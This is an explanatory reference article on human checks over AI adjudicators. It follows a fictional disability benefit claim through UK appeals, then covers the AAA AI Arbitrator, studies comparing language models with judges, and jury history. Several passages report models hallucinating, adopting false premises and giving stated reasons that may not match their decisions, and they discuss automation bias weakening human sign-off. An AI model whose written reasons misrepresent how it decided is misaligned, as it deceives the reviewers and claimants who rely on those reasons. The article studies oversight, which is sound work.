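# Human checks on AI adjudicators: juries, lay judges, appeals and human sign-off

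## What is a human check on a legal decision?

A human check on a legal decision is a point at which a person who did not make the decision can examine and change it. Appeal courts can correct trial judges, tribunals can overrule government departments, and juries can refuse to convict people the state has prosecuted. An adjudicator is whoever decides a particular person's case under legal rules. Adjudicators include judges, juries, tribunals, agency officials and arbitrators, who are private judges whom the parties to a dispute appoint. An AI adjudicator is an AI system whose output settles a case, or would settle it if nobody changed it.

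Courts and public agencies have started to use systems that come close to AI adjudicators, and they often stress that a person remains in charge. That person's powers and place in the process vary widely. An ordinary claim for a welfare benefit passes through most of the stages at which a person could be involved.

### One claim, from refusal to final appeal

Suppose that Anna Reid, a 52-year-old former warehouse worker with arthritis, applies for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main benefit for disabled adults in England and Wales. Reid is fictional, but the procedure and figures are those of the real system in 2026. That system may change soon. A press release from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026), reports that an official review has called for a replacement and that a government White Paper is due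 in the new year.

Reid fills in a form about how her condition affects her. A health professional at a private assessment company then writes a report, and a case manager at the department reads it and decides. Either person could change the result. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), 54% of the 3.6 million first decisions after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025 granted the benefit. Reid's case manager refuses her claim because the report describes her on a good day.

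Disability Rights UK's *Appeals and mandatory reconsiderations* explains that the refusal should come in writing, with reasons. Before Reid can take it to anyone outside the department, she must ask the department to look at it again. This step, called mandatory reconsideration, gives another official the chance to change the outcome. Claimants asked for it after 20% of the decisions in the five-year period, and the department changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed, but it does not change the outcome for Reid.

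She now has one month from the date on the reconsideration notice to appeal, according to Citizens Advice's *Challenging a PIP decision*. An appeal is a request that a higher body correct a decision. Hers goes to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. In 19% of appeals, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before any hearing.

If the department does not change its decision, three people hear the case. The Senior President of Tribunals' *Composition of the First-tier Tribunal* (2024) requires a judge, a doctor and a member with a "disability qualification", though a judge may sit alone where only a point of law is in dispute. The order on *Qualifications for Appointment of Members to the First-tier Tribunal and Upper Tribunal* (2008) requires the disability member to have experience of disabled people's needs, either from working with disabled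 people or from being disabled. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Grant Carson* profiles a serving member who has had a chronic arthritic condition since the age of seven.

Neither the doctor nor the disability member has to be a lawyer, so both resemble lay judges, citizens without legal training who decide cases with or instead of professional judges. Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024), in *Judgment by Peers*, call a bench that combines lay and professional judges a mixed court. Some countries seat ordinary citizens on these courts, for a single trial in Japan or a fixed term in Germany. Others choose lay judges for their knowledge or viewpoint. Austria's labour court, for instance, seats one lay judge for employers and one for employees. Reid's panel is like the Austrian court, since nobody picked its members at random.

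A reviewing body's standard of review is how far it defers to the decision in front of it. Reid's panel does not defer at all, which lawyers call review "de novo". It decides whether the department got her claim wrong, and it can hear her describe a bad day. Tribunals overturned 65% of the initial decisions that reached a hearing.

Suppose, though, that Reid asks to take part in her hearing, but the panel goes ahead without her and turns her down. She can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but its review is much narrower. Scope's *Appeal to the Upper Tribunal* explains that the judges look for a legal mistake by the panel below, so whether Reid can walk 200 metres is no longer the issue. She also needs permission to appeal, and if a salaried judge chaired her hearing, the same judge will normally be the first to consider her request. Her complaint is still a good one. In the Upper Tribunal's *PD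 v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), the judge held that a panel had acted unfairly in just this way.

When the Upper Tribunal finds a legal mistake, it can send the case back to a new panel or decide it afresh. In January 2025, it decided a case afresh after the department appealed. The Upper Tribunal (2025) agreed with the department that the panel below had made an error of law, but the judge's new decision still set aside the department's original ruling, more than seven years after an official had made it.

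Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body decided lawfully, not whether it decided well. Reid has a right of appeal, so she would seldom need judicial review to challenge the refusal of her own claim, but she might use it to challenge how the department handles claims in general.

She would meet a jury only if prosecutors charged her with fraud and the case went to the Crown Court. A jury is a group of citizens, drawn at random in most countries, who decide a case separately from the professional judge. In England and Wales, juries are the exception even in criminal law, since magistrates handle about 98% of criminal cases. Many magistrates are lay volunteers who receive training but need no legal qualification. In October 2026, ministers dropped a plan to hold many Crown Court trials without a jury after lawyers opposed it, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: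 Plans for juryless trials abandoned after backlash*. Hans and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of countries worldwide rely on lay people in some form to decide criminal cases.

### Automating the first decision

UK law allows a computer to take the place of Reid's case manager. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make the minister's decisions, and later amendments extended this power to PIP. It is less clear how the department will use AI. In a September 2026 answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said only that teams were considering how AI could affect the system.

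The same software could sit in Reid's case in four quite different ways.

| Arrangement | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | An official decides, with the machine's score or suggestion to hand | Reid can seek reconsideration and appeal |
| A human approves each decision ("human in the loop") | The machine produces a decision, and an official must approve or change it | Reid can seek reconsideration and appeal |
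| Humans see only appeals or samples | Nobody considers the claim | A person looks if Reid appeals, or if an auditor happens to draw her file |
| No human is involved | Nobody considers the claim | Any challenge goes to another machine, or nowhere |

The bottom two rows both describe full automation, meaning a decision takes legal effect before any person has considered the case. They differ only in what Reid can do next.

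The department's current trial with Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, falls in the top row. A model picks out claims for review and staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The model still has an effect before any official acts, because it helps decide whose claims are reviewed. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator has a human in the loop: it drafts awards for a human arbitrator to approve. In practice the two arrangements can be very similar, because an official who accepts every suggestion does much the same job as one who approves every draft. Both are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

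"AI" also covers at least three kinds of software here, and they go wrong in different ways. The oldest kind is a set of fixed rules written by programmers. PIP already has a rule that would be easy to code, under which the department automatically disallows a claim when the form misses its deadline. After the department changed the time allowed for returning forms, these refusals led to a spike in successful reconsiderations in July 2021. An error in a rule affects every case the rule covers, but a lawyer can read the rule and compare it with the statute.

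Statistical risk scores are based on past cases. The best-known come from American criminal courts, where tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, find that most of the tools in use rely on traditional statistics rather than machine learning, in which a computer fits its own formula to the data. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, gives whole-number weights to nine factors. Researchers often use a figure called the AUC to measure how well such tools rank risky defendants above safe ones. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Scores of that quality will misjudge many individuals even when the software works as intended. Somebody must also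 choose the score at which a person counts as "high risk", which means deciding which mistakes to tolerate.

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, could read Reid's form and medical report and draft a refusal with reasons. A person checking the draft has to test the reasons as well as the result, because language models can hallucinate (present false content as fact), for example by citing a court case that does not exist.

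### Five conditions of a working check

Having a person somewhere in the process is little assurance that a mistake will be caught. Five conditions seem necessary for an effective check. No statute lists them together; they are this reference's own test, which the later sections apply to each kind of check.

The checker must be independent of whoever made the decision. The department fell short of this with the reports that health professionals write on people like Reid. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) revealed the department's admission that the auditors who checked the quality of those reports were on secondment from the same private companies. The tribunals take more care. When the Upper Tribunal (2025) sent two benefit cases back for rehearing, it directed that the new panels exclude the members who had sat before.

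Enough information is a harder condition to define, because a person and a machine may not use the same evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, and a human judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U is whatever the judge notices that is missing from the data, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner. In Reid's case, X would include her diagnosis and her answers on the form, while U might be the way she lowers herself into a chair. A reviewer who sees only the machine's file doesn't have U, which removes much of the reason for having a person there. The reviewer also needs to know something about how f works, which can be difficult. The company behind COMPAS, for example, publishes only limited documentation of how its scores arise.

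A checker must have authority to change the result. The Upper Tribunal has this authority, as the 2017 case showed, and so does the official who reconsiders Reid's claim. An auditor who can only write a critical report lacks it and so is not a checker.

It is easy to overlook whether reviewers have the time and motive to look closely at a decision. Mandatory reconsideration provides rare evidence that this matters. In 2019 the department began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence before it reconsidered. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. This was not a controlled experiment, and the extra evidence presumably mattered as much as the extra effort. But the officials had no new powers, and gathering the evidence took time.

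The last condition is reach, the share of decisions that a check touches. Reid's tribunal does badly on reach, though it does well on the other four conditions. Claimants appealed against only 7% of first decisions, and tribunals overturned 3% of all first decisions at a hearing. Many of the other claimants had won, so they had nothing to appeal. Even if every appeal had come from a claimant refused outright, though, only about 15% of refusals would have been appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to persist, so the share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong may be lower than 65%. But *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, warned that having to go through reconsideration and then appeal was causing claimants to drop out even when they had a good case.

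Reach matters even more when a machine makes the first decision, because under full automation an appeal may be the first time a person considers the claim. Judicial review could fill part of the gap. An article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* argues that automated benefit decisions without human oversight may be unlawful, either as an improper delegation of the official's power or as a "fettering" of discretion (applying a rigid rule where the law calls for judgment). But that argument assumes a human overseer would make a difference.

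We therefore need to ask separately whether juries, lay judges, appeals and judicial review restrain the human officials they were designed for, and whether these checks, or similar ones, would restrain a machine. A machine has no career to protect and can refuse claims far faster than an official can read them.

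## How far do AI systems already decide cases, and how well?

In late 2026 many judges use AI systems, but there is little evidence of any that decide court cases alone. In the US and South Korea, judges still make the decisions, with AI as an aid. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22% used AI weekly or daily. South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop its own language model for sentencing.

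Private arbitration has gone further than the courts.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a nonprofit that administers about half a million disputes a year. In November 2025 it launched the AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it, or the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. According to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. It consists of about 20 AI agents, programs that each handle one part of the work.

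Suppose a builder claims that a supplier delivered steel beams three weeks late, and the supplier replies that the builder changed the order. Under the process described in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, each side submits a position statement, its evidence and the legal authorities it relies on. The software summarises these, and each side can correct the summary. The software then produces a timeline and a list of key issues, such as whether the builder changed the order, and the parties can comment on both.

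A human arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes how the arbitrator clicks through a series of screens to confirm or edit each key issue. The software writes an analysis of each issue, which the arbitrator can give feedback on, and then drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator revises the draft where necessary, signs it and issues it as a binding decision.

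The arbitrator has full authority to change the result and sees every case, so the system does well on two of the five conditions of a working check. It is less clear that the arbitrator has enough information. Feiner notes that an arbitrator in an ordinary case might have to read hundreds of pages to get started, whereas here the reading begins with the machine's summaries. Starting from summaries presumably accounts for much of the saving, but it also makes it easier to miss something the software left out. The parties' own check helps, because the builder knows the documents and has every reason to complain about a wrong delivery date. But the parties never see the analyses of the key issues or the draft award. If the draft misreads the contract, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake, and the parties won't find out whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

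Hardly anyone seems to have used the system so far. In February 2026 Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's president, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that it had one case. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reported that the system had not issued an award by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA does not appear to have published a count since.

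The AAA also does not seem to have published how often arbitrators change the drafts. It told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human arbitrator. That comparison probably comes from testing, since the system had only just opened. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often arbitrators disagree with each other. If they disagree in a third of cases, the AI's record is far less reassuring than if they disagree in one case out of fifty. McCormack said that a law professor, John Choi, had compared the system with human arbitrators and that the results were "excellent", but the study was not yet public.

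The claims about speed need similar caution. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the American Arbitration Association published before the launch, reports that in "early testing" cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Akin reports a projection of 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. The two estimates of time saved differ, and none of these figures can have come from a body of completed cases.

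The American Arbitration Association (AAA) had promised to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute during 2026. But in June the association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* still said the future "may include" more dispute types, and no expansion seems to have been announced since. A companion product, the Resolution Simulator, has a wider scope. Dechert, also a law firm, said in April that the simulator would cover commercial as well as construction disputes from June. But it only gives one party a non-binding prediction.

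The AAA's long-term ambition is much larger. In *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, an interview published by McKinsey, which helped build the tool, McCormack said the tool could let the association handle ten times its present caseload. If a person must still sign every award, the AAA would need many more arbitrators, or its arbitrators would have to spend much less time on each case. Spending less time would weaken the check as the number of decisions grew.

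At least one company wants to replace human arbitrators altogether. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren present Arbitrus, a private arbitrator intended to be fully automated. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000, but they are selling it, and there is no public record of what has happened to its awards. The law professor Amy Schmitz also doubts that US arbitration law would support an award that no human had signed (Bloomberg Government, *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). A human signature may therefore help an award hold up in court even if the signer caught no errors.

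### Estonia and China

Many articles report that some countries have already replaced judges with machines. *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (Mystal, 2026) says that Estonia uses AI judges for small claims and that the Chinese government claims AI adjudicates millions of cases a year.

The story that Estonia was developing a robot judge for small claims spread after a 2019 article in the magazine *Wired*. Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied it in 2022, saying it was not developing a robot judge for small claims or any other court procedure. People may have found the story easy to believe because Estonia has heavily digitised its courts.

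China's courts are harder to assess from outside. Under a programme known as "smart courts", they have put records and hearings online and use AI widely. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed them that AI may assist a judge but may not rule in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. The policy doesn't show how judges use AI in practice, since a judge who signed every machine-written draft would still comply with it on paper.

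Mystal also reports that AI-judged cases in Beijing took an average of 40 days from registration to resolution, with hearings of 37 minutes, and that parties accepted 98% of rulings without appeal. A human judge who held short hearings by video could produce the same numbers, so they do not establish who made the decisions. The low appeal rate is not evidence of accuracy either, because the PIP figures suggest that many people with good cases never appeal.

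### Tests against human judges

Most of the evidence about how well AI systems decide cases comes from experiments, because there are so few live decisions to examine. In the best-known experiments, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave language models the same problems that other researchers had given to real judges.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) used a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Across four versions, the defendant was portrayed as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision was either consistent with precedent or not. If only the law matters, the defendant's portrayal should not affect the outcome.

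Sympathy made almost no difference to the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which depended strongly on precedent. The 31 US federal judges in the original experiment were influenced by sympathy, but precedent had no noticeable effect on them. Law students had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, and none worked. They call the model a formalist, meaning it decides strictly by the legal rule, without regard to sympathy or fairness in the particular case.

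Thirty-one judges is a small sample for an experiment with four versions, only about eight for each. A second paper by Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism*, used 61 federal judges and a newer model, GPT-5. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger getting a lift from a friend is injured in a car accident. The court has to decide which place's law applies, a question lawyers call choice of law. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule gives a fixed answer, for example that the law of the place of the accident applies, while under a standard the court weighs several connections with each place.

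GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the judges followed it in 52%. The judges did better with the rule than with the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the judges made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

The experiment does not show that judges get half of their real cases wrong. Nobody's money depended on the answers, and the researchers needed a problem with a right answer, which many disputes don't have. The score also doesn't distinguish slips from deliberate departures from the rule. Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote a passage from the first paper in which Posner and Saran call the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Whether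 judges should do this is a moral question that no accuracy score can settle. Still, on a well-defined legal question with agreed facts, the model was clearly more reliable than the judges.

The largest of these studies, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), suggests that "formalist" is not quite the right word. It compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Participants and models decided short case descriptions in which a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances.

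The human participants balanced legal rules and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the litigant, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained much more rigid than people.

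A human judge balances rules against fairness case by case, and an appeal court can examine how. With these models, whoever wrote the prompt would make much of that choice. An official could shift thousands of decisions by changing one sentence of the prompt, and a reviewer who looked only at individual cases would miss the change.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports something similar from a survey of 25 questions about what is "reasonable", a word that many legal tests use. The models' typical answers were fairly close to people's, but people's answers were much more spread out. The study measured the gap with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

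D = max |H(x) − M(x)|

Here H(x) is the share of human answers at or below x, and M(x) is the corresponding share of model answers. D is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. The difference was statistically significant for 23 of the 25 questions, but D reached 0.5 for only four of them.

Less variation is usually good. Two people with the same disability should get the same answer, whichever official reads the form. But if a model misreads the rule about walking 200 metres, it will probably misread it for everyone in Anna Reid's position. Case managers make different mistakes, so a claimant who loses with one might have won with another. A consistent error is more damaging while it lasts, though its pattern may make it easier to find and correct.

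### A mock jury and some harder exams

In October 2025 UNC School of Law in North Carolina held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors. The fictional robbery case was modelled on a real juvenile case that Professor Joseph Kennedy had defended. Law students argued both sides, and the organisers gave the models the testimony as text. The prosecution argued that the defendant, a 17-year-old Black student, had assisted the robbery through his presence and position at the scene. The defence replied that his presence could not prove a shared intention beyond reasonable doubt. After several rounds of deliberation, all three models voted to acquit. In the real case, a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeal court had upheld the conviction.

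This is weak evidence about accuracy. It was a single trial with three models, the script only resembled the original case, and we don't know whether the real judge was right. But it illustrates that applying the law strictly does not always favour the state, since the burden of proof is also a legal rule and the models applied it in the defendant's favour.

Models have done worse on other tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several of them the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. On average they scored 72% for factual correctness but below 40% for legal reasoning. The judges who marked the papers complained of basic errors in legal logic and procedure. One remark was that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which suggests that a busy official approving drafts could miss such errors. The researchers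 also had a language model mark the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'. That counts against using one model to check another, at least with the models of 2025.

The Polish exam requires a candidate to draft a judgment in the proper form and work through a specialised body of national law, while the judges in Posner and Saran's Chicago experiments had one question to answer. The two results are compatible, because a model can be excellent at applying a rule it is given and much worse at finding the right rule and building a judgment around it.

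Models have improved quickly since then. Ho and Martin report that by August 2026 the best model scored nearly 89% on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. They also describe a blinded study in which contract law professors compared AI answers to common problems with answers by other professors, and preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of the answers by one of their colleagues.

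Ho and Martin also found that a recent model could be misled by a false premise. They asked it questions based on a real case about TikTok, one of which misstated what an earlier case had decided, and the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. In a courtroom, the other side's lawyer would probably object to such an error, but a benefit claimant without a lawyer might not notice it. An AI adjudicator that adopted an official's mistaken premise could then write a persuasive refusal.

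The tools judges use may also be worse than the best models. The judges in the survey were more likely to use AI built into legal research products than general-purpose systems. An evaluation Ho co-wrote found that leading products of this kind hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The vendors told Feiner they had changed their products significantly since that research. But in August 2026 Ho and Martin asked one such product to compare several states' open-meetings laws, and for Pennsylvania it analysed a municipal pensions law instead.

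### What the tests leave out

In nearly all these tests, the researchers write down the facts, and the judge or model applies the law to them. Much of the difficulty in a real case is in establishing the facts. In Reid's case the law is fairly simple, and the argument is about how far she can walk on most days. A test version might state that "the claimant can walk 150 metres", but a tribunal has to work that out from a form, a medical report and her own account, which may disagree.

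The same applies to witnesses. If the loading-dock worker says that the steel arrived the day before the date on the delivery note, somebody has to decide whether to believe the worker or the note. The AI Arbitrator accepts written statements, but the AAA decided not to let it evaluate live witnesses, and McCormack expected the human arbitrator to take over if a case needed them. The North Carolina jurors received only text, which left out tone and hesitation. These are part of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call U, the things a judge notices that are missing from the data. It is unclear how much the models lose without them, because people often misjudge who is lying. A fair test would need cases in which the truth later came out, and none of these experiments used such cases.

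Real cases also have advocates who are trying to win. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to test how much an advocate's skill matters, with language models of differing ability acting as advocates and 20 model set-ups judging the same arguments. If a stronger advocate can turn a losing case into a winning one, richer parties will have an advantage, as they arguably do with human judges. In the tests, a model occasionally named one side the winner after reasoning that seemed to favour the other. Relatedly, Posner said in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. This is a problem for a reviewer who has only the written reasons, though a human judge's reasons can mislead in the same way.

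Finally, some cases have no agreed right answer. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether a contract is a promise that a party ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. The answer could affect how an arbitrator treats a builder who abandons one job for a better-paid one. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model for legal work amounts to choosing between these views, and suggests that parties who expect AI to help decide their disputes should name a "model of record" in advance. Two companies with good lawyers could negotiate over which model to name, but the department would choose the model for Reid.

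## Do juries and lay judges really check officials?

If Anna Reid stood trial for benefit fraud in the Crown Court, no minister or official could choose who decided her case. A computer would pick people at random from the electoral register, and twelve of them would hear the evidence. They would serve for about two weeks. None of them would need the government's goodwill to keep a job, and if they acquitted Reid, they would never have to explain why.

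These features are the basis of an old claim that ordinary citizens restrain the state. Random selection makes it hard for officials to fill a jury with allies. A juror who serves once has no judicial career for anyone to threaten and no time to get used to convicting people. An acquittal without reasons is hard to challenge because a higher court has no reasoning to fault. The Jury Alliance's *No Juries, No Justice*, a British campaign page, calls juries a "vital constitutional check on the government" and adds that "no jury will convict someone under an unjust law".

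The last part is wrong, since an English jury convicted Oscar Wilde in 1895 under a law that almost everyone would now call unjust. But juries do sometimes refuse to convict under a law they dislike. They can acquit against the law or the evidence when they think a conviction unjust, a power lawyers call jury equity and Americans call jury nullification.

No English statute gives jurors the power to acquit according to their conscience. They have it because several protections together prevent anyone from stopping them. A judge may never order jurors to convict, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Wang* (2005). Jurors commit an offence if they reveal what they said in the jury room, and prosecutors generally cannot appeal against an acquittal. Judges don't tell jurors about this power, though. In 2023 Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside a London court with a placard telling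 jurors they could acquit according to their conscience. The Solicitor General tried to bring contempt proceedings against her, but the High Court refused permission in 2024.

### Where the claim comes from

Warner's placard echoed a case from 1670. A London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of unlawful assembly for preaching in the street. The court locked the jurors up for two nights without food. When they still would not convict, it fined them. Edward Bushell, one of the jurors, went to prison rather than pay. In *Bushell's Case*, Chief Justice Vaughan freed him and ruled that a judge could not punish jurors for their verdict.

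Vaughan's reasoning was narrower than the legend suggests. He argued that a judge could not know that jurors had gone against the evidence, because they came from the neighbourhood and might know things not mentioned in court. His argument resembles the point that a human judge may notice things missing from a machine's data. Vaughan's rule survives, but his original reason for it has largely gone, because modern jurors are supposed to decide only on what they hear in court.

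William Blackstone made the political argument a century later in the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), which described a "two-fold barrier" between the people and the Crown. A grand jury of citizens had to approve a serious charge before trial, and then a trial jury had to convict. Blackstone worried that governments, though unlikely to abolish juries openly, would gradually move cases to more convenient tribunals, and he thought that preventing this was worth some delay. England has since abolished its grand juries, but the United States still requires them for serious federal charges.

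Alexis de Tocqueville, a French visitor to the United States, called the jury above all a political institution in *Democracy in America* (1835). He thought that jury service taught people to govern themselves. Hans and colleagues cite a modern study that gives this some support, in which people became more likely to vote after serving on criminal juries. They also report that countries with lay participation score higher on measures of democracy, though they note that democracies may be more willing to give citizens a role. But Tocqueville also thought that jurors in civil cases relied so heavily on the judge for guidance that the jury increased the judge's influence.

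The English judge Patrick Devlin gave the best-known modern version of this argument in *Trial by Jury* (1956). He argued that a tyrant who had subdued Parliament would attack the jury next, because no tyrant could safely leave a subject's freedom in the hands of twelve fellow citizens. This treats the jury as insurance against tyranny. The argument could be sound even if juries made no difference in ordinary years, so statistics from those years can't refute it. They can show how much juries cost and whether many defendants get a jury trial.

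The US Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968). Gary Duncan, a Black 19-year-old, had received 60 days in jail for allegedly slapping a white boy on the elbow. The offence carried up to two years, but Louisiana had refused him a jury. The Court held that states must offer a jury for serious crimes, as a protection against an overzealous prosecutor and "the compliant, biased, or eccentric judge". This reasoning applies to ordinary trials as well as to tyranny, so we can test it against what juries do.

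### Ponting, Colston and the grand juries

The usual English example is the trial of Clive Ponting. In 1984 Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, sent an MP documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* during the Falklands War. The documents suggested that ministers had misled Parliament. Prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which allowed disclosures that an official had a duty to make "in the interest of the State". The judge told the jury that the interest of the state meant the policy of the government of the day. Ponting admitted sending the documents, so he had almost no defence on that reading, but the jury acquitted him in February 1985.

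It is hard to imagine a professional judge on the government payroll acquitting Ponting, and the judge in this case directed the jury towards conviction. But a jury's acquittal spares only the defendant and leaves the law in place, and it can even provoke ministers into tightening that law. In 1989 Parliament replaced the section Ponting was charged under with a new law that contains no public interest defence.

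The Colston case is a weaker example of a jury ignoring the law than people often assume. In June 2020 protesters in Bristol pulled down a statue of Edward Colston, a seventeenth-century slave trader, and rolled it into the harbour. Four of them stood trial for criminal damage, and a jury acquitted them in January 2022. The judge had let the jurors consider several legal defences, including that a conviction would interfere disproportionately with the defendants' right to protest, and the jurors may have accepted one of them. Juries give no reasons, so nobody knows whether this one ignored the law, though newspapers treated the verdict that way. The Attorney General later referred the proportionality defence to the Court of Appeal, which ruled that it should not be available for damage of this kind. The acquittals stood.

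The most striking recent evidence comes from American grand juries. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and 12 of them must agree before prosecutors can bring a felony charge. An indictment is much easier to get than a conviction at trial. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) explains that grand jurors hear only the government's side and need only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. In 2010 federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics recorded 11 in which a grand jury refused to indict.

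That changed in 2025. In Washington, where President Trump had sent extra federal officers, three successive grand juries refused to indict a woman accused of assaulting an FBI agent. Another refused to indict a man on a felony charge for throwing a sandwich at a border officer. In December two grand juries in Virginia, about a week apart, declined to indict Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud. In January 2026 Techdirt's *Welcome To The Resistance… Grand Juries?* (2026) argued that the old joke that a grand jury would indict a ham sandwich no longer held.

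Grand juries have continued to refuse indictments. On 27 October 2026, one in Washington declined to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her 2022 testimony to Congress about the Capitol riot. Three days later, another declined to indict a person accused of voting in two places in the 2024 election, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report.

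These cases are better evidence for the constitutional claim than Ponting's, because there are more of them and the grand jurors had heard no defence lawyer. Reason notes that the Justice Department's manual tells prosecutors not to bring charges unless the evidence will probably be enough to convict at trial. A prosecutor who cannot meet the far lower standard for an indictment, with nobody arguing the other side, has probably brought a bad case.

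Another possible explanation is political, since Washington votes overwhelmingly Democratic and grand jurors there may be readier to doubt this administration than another one. Both explanations could be true. There seems to be no public count of the indictments the same grand juries approved, so we can't say how often they refuse.

If a grand jury refuses to indict, prosecutors can go to another one, as they did with James, or bring a lesser charge that needs no indictment. They brought lesser charges against both the woman accused of assault and the sandwich thrower, but trial juries, Blackstone's second barrier, acquitted both defendants.

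The long record before 2025 is ambiguous. Grand jurors' refusal rate was close to zero, which could mean that prosecutors brought only strong cases or that grand jurors approved whatever they saw. Similarly, if an official approves nearly all of a machine's drafts, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the drafts are good or the official approves whatever the machine produces.

### How often juries disagree with judges

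Famous cases are weak evidence of what juries routinely do. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) is the classic study of that question. They asked judges to record, on a questionnaire for each criminal jury trial they presided over, the jury's verdict and the verdict they would have given alone. 555 judges reported on 3,576 trials.

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted | Jury could not agree |
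|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 13.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Judge would have convicted | 16.9% | 62.0% | 4.4% |

The judge and jury agreed in 75.4% of trials. Hans and colleagues treat this as reassurance that jurors are competent, and it does count against the idea that juries decide more or less at random. But the figure sounds more impressive than it is. Leave out the hung juries, and judges would have convicted in 83.5% of the remaining trials while juries convicted in 67.9%. Two deciders who ignored the evidence altogether, but convicted at those rates, would still agree fairly often:

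0.835 × 0.679 + 0.165 × 0.321 ≈ 0.62

So the real comparison is between 62% agreement by chance and the 80% that Kalven and Zeisel observed once hung juries are left out.

The disagreements matter more here, because a jury that always agreed with the judge would add no restraint. Cases in which the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted were nearly eight times as common as the reverse. Judges alone would have acquitted in about 17% of the trials, and juries acquitted in about 30%. Juries therefore made convictions considerably harder for prosecutors to win, which is consistent with the constitutional argument.

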